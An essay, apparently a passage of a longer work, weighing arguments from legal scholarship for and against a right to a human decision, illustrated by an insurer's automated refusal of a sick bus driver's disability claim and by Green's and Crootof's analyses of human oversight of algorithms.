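1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously harms another person owes her reasons and must answer for them.
2. Only a person can give reasons and answer for them.
3. Therefore, a person must make every such decision.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts the first premise because governments constantly act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives no reason when it refuses to hear a case. But the insurer took the driver's premiums for years in return for a promise to pay if she fell ill, so it owes her an explanation if it won't pay.

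The usual objection to the second premise is that people often invent their reasons after deciding. Huq adds that other people's minds are black boxes too, and that engineers build reasons into a system when they choose its goals and data. Still, a reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how someone reached the decision. If a doctor refuses the driver's claim because, he says, she can sit at a wheel for six hours, she can produce evidence that she can't. The doctor must then withdraw the refusal or find a better reason. He will also have trouble approving the next claimant who can sit for seven hours.

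One argument for requiring a human is that a person has something to lose if what they say is false, and software does not. But the company that uses the software also has something to lose, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misinformed Moffatt, a customer. This is the weak point of the argument, because someone can answer for a decision without having made it.

A doctor who signed the system's refusal of the driver could only guess at the reasons for it, and her explanation might well mislead. The insurer can therefore be accountable without a human deciding on the driver's illness, but it needs a named executive who can explain why it uses the system, how often the system is wrong and what the insurer does for the people the system wrongly refuses.

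People may still trust a decision more if a person took part. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which legal decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved. But legitimacy depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. An insurer might therefore gain more trust by no longer buying data about its customers than by having a doctor sign its decisions.

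### A machine treats a person as a data point

Many Europeans regard a human decision as a matter of dignity.

1. Everyone has a right to treatment as a person and not as an object.
2. A machine that decides alone on a serious matter reduces a person to her data, and so treats her as an object.
3. A human decision-maker treats her as a person.
4. Therefore, everyone has a right to a human decision on serious matters.

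Huq finds "dignity" too vague to support a right, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. But a vague word can still have clear applications. As Huq notes, Germany's Constitutional Court relied on dignity when it overturned a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane.

His objection to the second premise is better. A claimant who goes before an official has to reveal her weaknesses to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in minutes or dislike her. The driver might find it easier to describe her worst days on a form than to three doctors across a table.

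One reply is that the insurer's doctors could one day be in the driver's position, while software never could. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson developed this idea for courts in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains the underlying principle that whoever dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. This is a good reason to want human judges, but a weaker reason to want the insurer's doctors to decide, since they may have much better insurance than the driver.

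The third premise does not hold for the warehouse manager who clicked "approve". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the argument, in which human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weaker one, in which the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as hearing the claimant's side. They suggest that the weaker version may be easier to accept. It also explains what was wrong with the manager's click, which is hard to explain using the strong version.

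The strong version supports a human decision in the driver's case, since none of its premises is about errors. But replacing the system with the panel would lead to 400 more wrong decisions, and telling a sick woman that she is fit to drive a bus shows her little respect. It seems right to tell claimants how often each is wrong and let them choose before either has decided, because dignity is a poor reason to force the panel on someone who prefers the system.

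### Only a person can see what is special in a case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment as a matter of individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a related worry about courts, which is that predictive algorithms rely on knowledge of populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

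1. Everyone is entitled to a decision on the merits of her own case.
2. A machine decides by generalising from other cases.
3. A person can judge a case on its own merits.
4. Therefore, a person should make serious decisions.

Taken literally, the first premise would forbid an insurer to compare claims, and so to treat like cases alike. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more workable version, which accepts rules but tests them on how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are, and how much harm they could do. A shop could then use a crude rule to hand out vouchers, but the insurer would need a much better one to refuse someone an income.

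A system can consider more facts about a claimant than any doctor could, which counts against the second premise, but it can still miss the fact that matters. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, software estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. Huq would prefer to correct the system, which would help every later patient too. But somebody has to notice the omission first, because designers can't list every relevant fact in advance.

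The third premise is also open to doubt, because an experienced doctor generalises from her patients much as software does from its data. Her advantage is that she can ask a new question when an answer surprises her, but reviewers in the insurer's tests caught none of the system's errors. This suggests that a doctor would not have seen what the system missed about the driver's illness.

But the tests measured only whether claimants were too ill to work. Suppose the driver also sent her form four days late because she was in hospital, and her policy allows the insurer to waive the deadline. The system can apply the deadline correctly, but someone still has to decide whether it would be fair to waive it, and later medical evidence won't settle that question.

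Huq might call this a plea for mercy, to which nobody has a right. The driver may have no right to the waiver, but she can reasonably expect someone to consider it. Huq also accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Individual justice therefore still supports a human decision on the deadline, though not on the diagnosis.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, respond to people who would replace human decision-makers because humans are so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself.

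This seriously challenges the insurer's figures. If its system counts hospital visits, "too ill to work" may gradually come to mean "often in hospital", which would exclude a driver who spends her bad days in bed at home. The test would miss this if the later medical evidence was also mostly hospital records. The insurer therefore needs people to decide what counts as an error before it can claim to have halved the number of errors.

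### Huq's right to a better machine

Huq's article begins with a case that seems to refute his argument. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance at federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it is a poor basis for a general right, because human review would also produce errors, which get no publicity. After 2005, US federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it.

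In his view, limiting review to people who appeal doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong people may appeal. For every Catherine Taylor there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" whom the system rightly refused but who persuades a human reviewer to overturn the refusal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. If they succeed more often than families with good cases, appeals make the grades less accurate.

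Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves much of the detail for later work. A wrong decision would not by itself violate this right, just as a fair criminal trial can convict an innocent person.

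The insurer's system could well meet this standard, so Huq's argument favours using it to diagnose the driver. That is hard on the driver, who has no income and is entitled only to a system that is usually correct. But if the system and the panel make the same kinds of error, the panel would leave more people in her position.

That condition is important for a business. Suppose the panel's 800 errors are 400 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful payments, while 390 of the system's 400 errors are wrongful refusals. The system makes half as many errors, but sick claimants gain almost nothing and the insurer saves a great deal. Huq wrote about decisions by the state and deliberately excluded private businesses. If his right were applied to a business that profits from certain errors, it would need a limit on each kind of error and an outsider to check the figures, since the driver can't test the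 system herself.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Huq thinks human review is often unnecessary. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks relying on it is dangerous. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents, and found three approaches. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that people have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

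He first argues that people can't do the job these policies assign them. Agencies adopt algorithms because these predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they really were.

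Green's second criticism is that the promise of human oversight leads people to accept bad systems. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's doubts about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

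Human oversight also gives leaders someone to blame when a system fails, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms run alone. He wants the institution to justify the tool before anyone uses it.

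1. The agency rules out uses that would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
2. It assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with stricter standards for more serious decisions.
3. If people are to work with the algorithm, researchers first test the combination on members of the public and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency goes ahead only if the algorithm improves decisions and people can do the oversight expected of them.
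4. The agency plans how to monitor the arrangement once it is in use.
5. It publishes its justification and waits for public review and approval.

The second step leads to different divisions of work:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
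| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, the insurer could let its system decide who is too ill to work, if that decision needs little discretion, and have a person handle the missed deadline. It could not present a doctor's signature as a safeguard, because its own tests showed that the doctor would catch no errors.

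Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government, but his final step doesn't transfer easily to businesses. An insurer has no voters, and it would resist publishing details that competitors could copy. A regulator could review the evidence instead. Waiting for approval would also lead to more errors, 400 for every 10,000 claims that the panel decided in the meantime. Even so, the burden of proof seems to belong with the business, because it has the records and chose the system.

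Some later writers accept much of Green's diagnosis but still support human involvement. Solove and Matsumi concede that people often review algorithmic output badly, which is a reason to have people make moral decisions themselves instead of checking a machine's answers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) attributes many failures to technical design choices outside the reviewer's control. It criticises British and EU law for focusing on certain human-in-the-loop arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and recommends that the law consider how well different arrangements work when assigning responsibility.

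### Nine jobs for the human

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers make a mistake when they require a human without first deciding what the human is for. They blame the habit of comparing what "men are better at" with what "machines are better at", which engineers call "MABA-MABA". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the original list for air traffic control in 1951. This way of thinking can lead people to assume that adding a flexible human to a consistent machine will produce the strengths of both.

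A human and a machine working together can fail in ways that neither would alone. In 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed some of its safeguards. The change gave the crew more control but made the ship less safe. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one.

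Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a law might give the human:

1. Corrective: fixing factual errors, adapting a decision to unusual circumstances or countering bias.
2. Resilience: taking over when the system fails, or stopping it in an emergency.
3. Justificatory: giving reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
4. Dignitary: protecting the dignity of the people affected.
5. Accountability: bearing legal liability or blame.
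6. Stand-in: serving as proof that someone has done something, or representing other people and human values.
7. Friction: slowing the system down.
8. "Warm body": keeping a job for a human.
9. Interface: helping people to use the system.

One person can have several of these roles, and the list deliberately includes bad reasons for wanting a human as well as good ones. Lawmakers still have to choose which role to require, but a law that specifies the role gives an inspector something to test. If the law requires only that a human be involved, the insurer could comply by employing someone just to take the blame.

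The driver's insurer needs someone who can pay claims by hand when the system breaks down, and someone to help a claimant who is too exhausted to finish the form. Neither has to be a doctor, and the insurer does not need anyone to correct diagnoses. The person who considers missed deadlines needs the authority to make exceptions, which the other two may not need. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people and machine.

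### Cost and delay

Businesses object that human decisions are expensive and slow. If three doctors each spent an hour on each of 10,000 claims, the work would take 30,000 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost the insurer $4.5 million. The panel would also make twice as many errors, and sick people would wait longer for their income. Huq quotes the judge Henry Friendly as observing that at some point the cost of a further safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit.

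The law professor Orly Lobel goes further and, according to Crootof and colleagues, would in some circumstances prohibit people from taking part in automated decisions if they would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in 2023. A ban would be a sensible default for the insurer's diagnoses, at least once an outsider has checked the insurer's figures, with an exception for claimants who choose the panel.

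A delay in paying a sick bus driver benefits nobody, but human involvement is occasionally meant to slow decisions down. Huq gives the example of armed drones, where keeping a person in the loop might usefully limit how often a state kills.

The objection about cost is much weaker when the human has a narrower task. If 300 of the 10,000 claimants ask the insurer to waive a deadline, and one employee spends an hour on each request, the work would cost $45,000 at the same hourly rate. That is a hundredth of the cost of the panel, and nobody else's payment would have to wait.

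A business that wants to drop human review altogether should first have evidence as good as the insurer's, including a comparison with its best people when they have enough time. Comparing the system with a tired employee who has ninety seconds per file would prove much less, because the business could give her more time.
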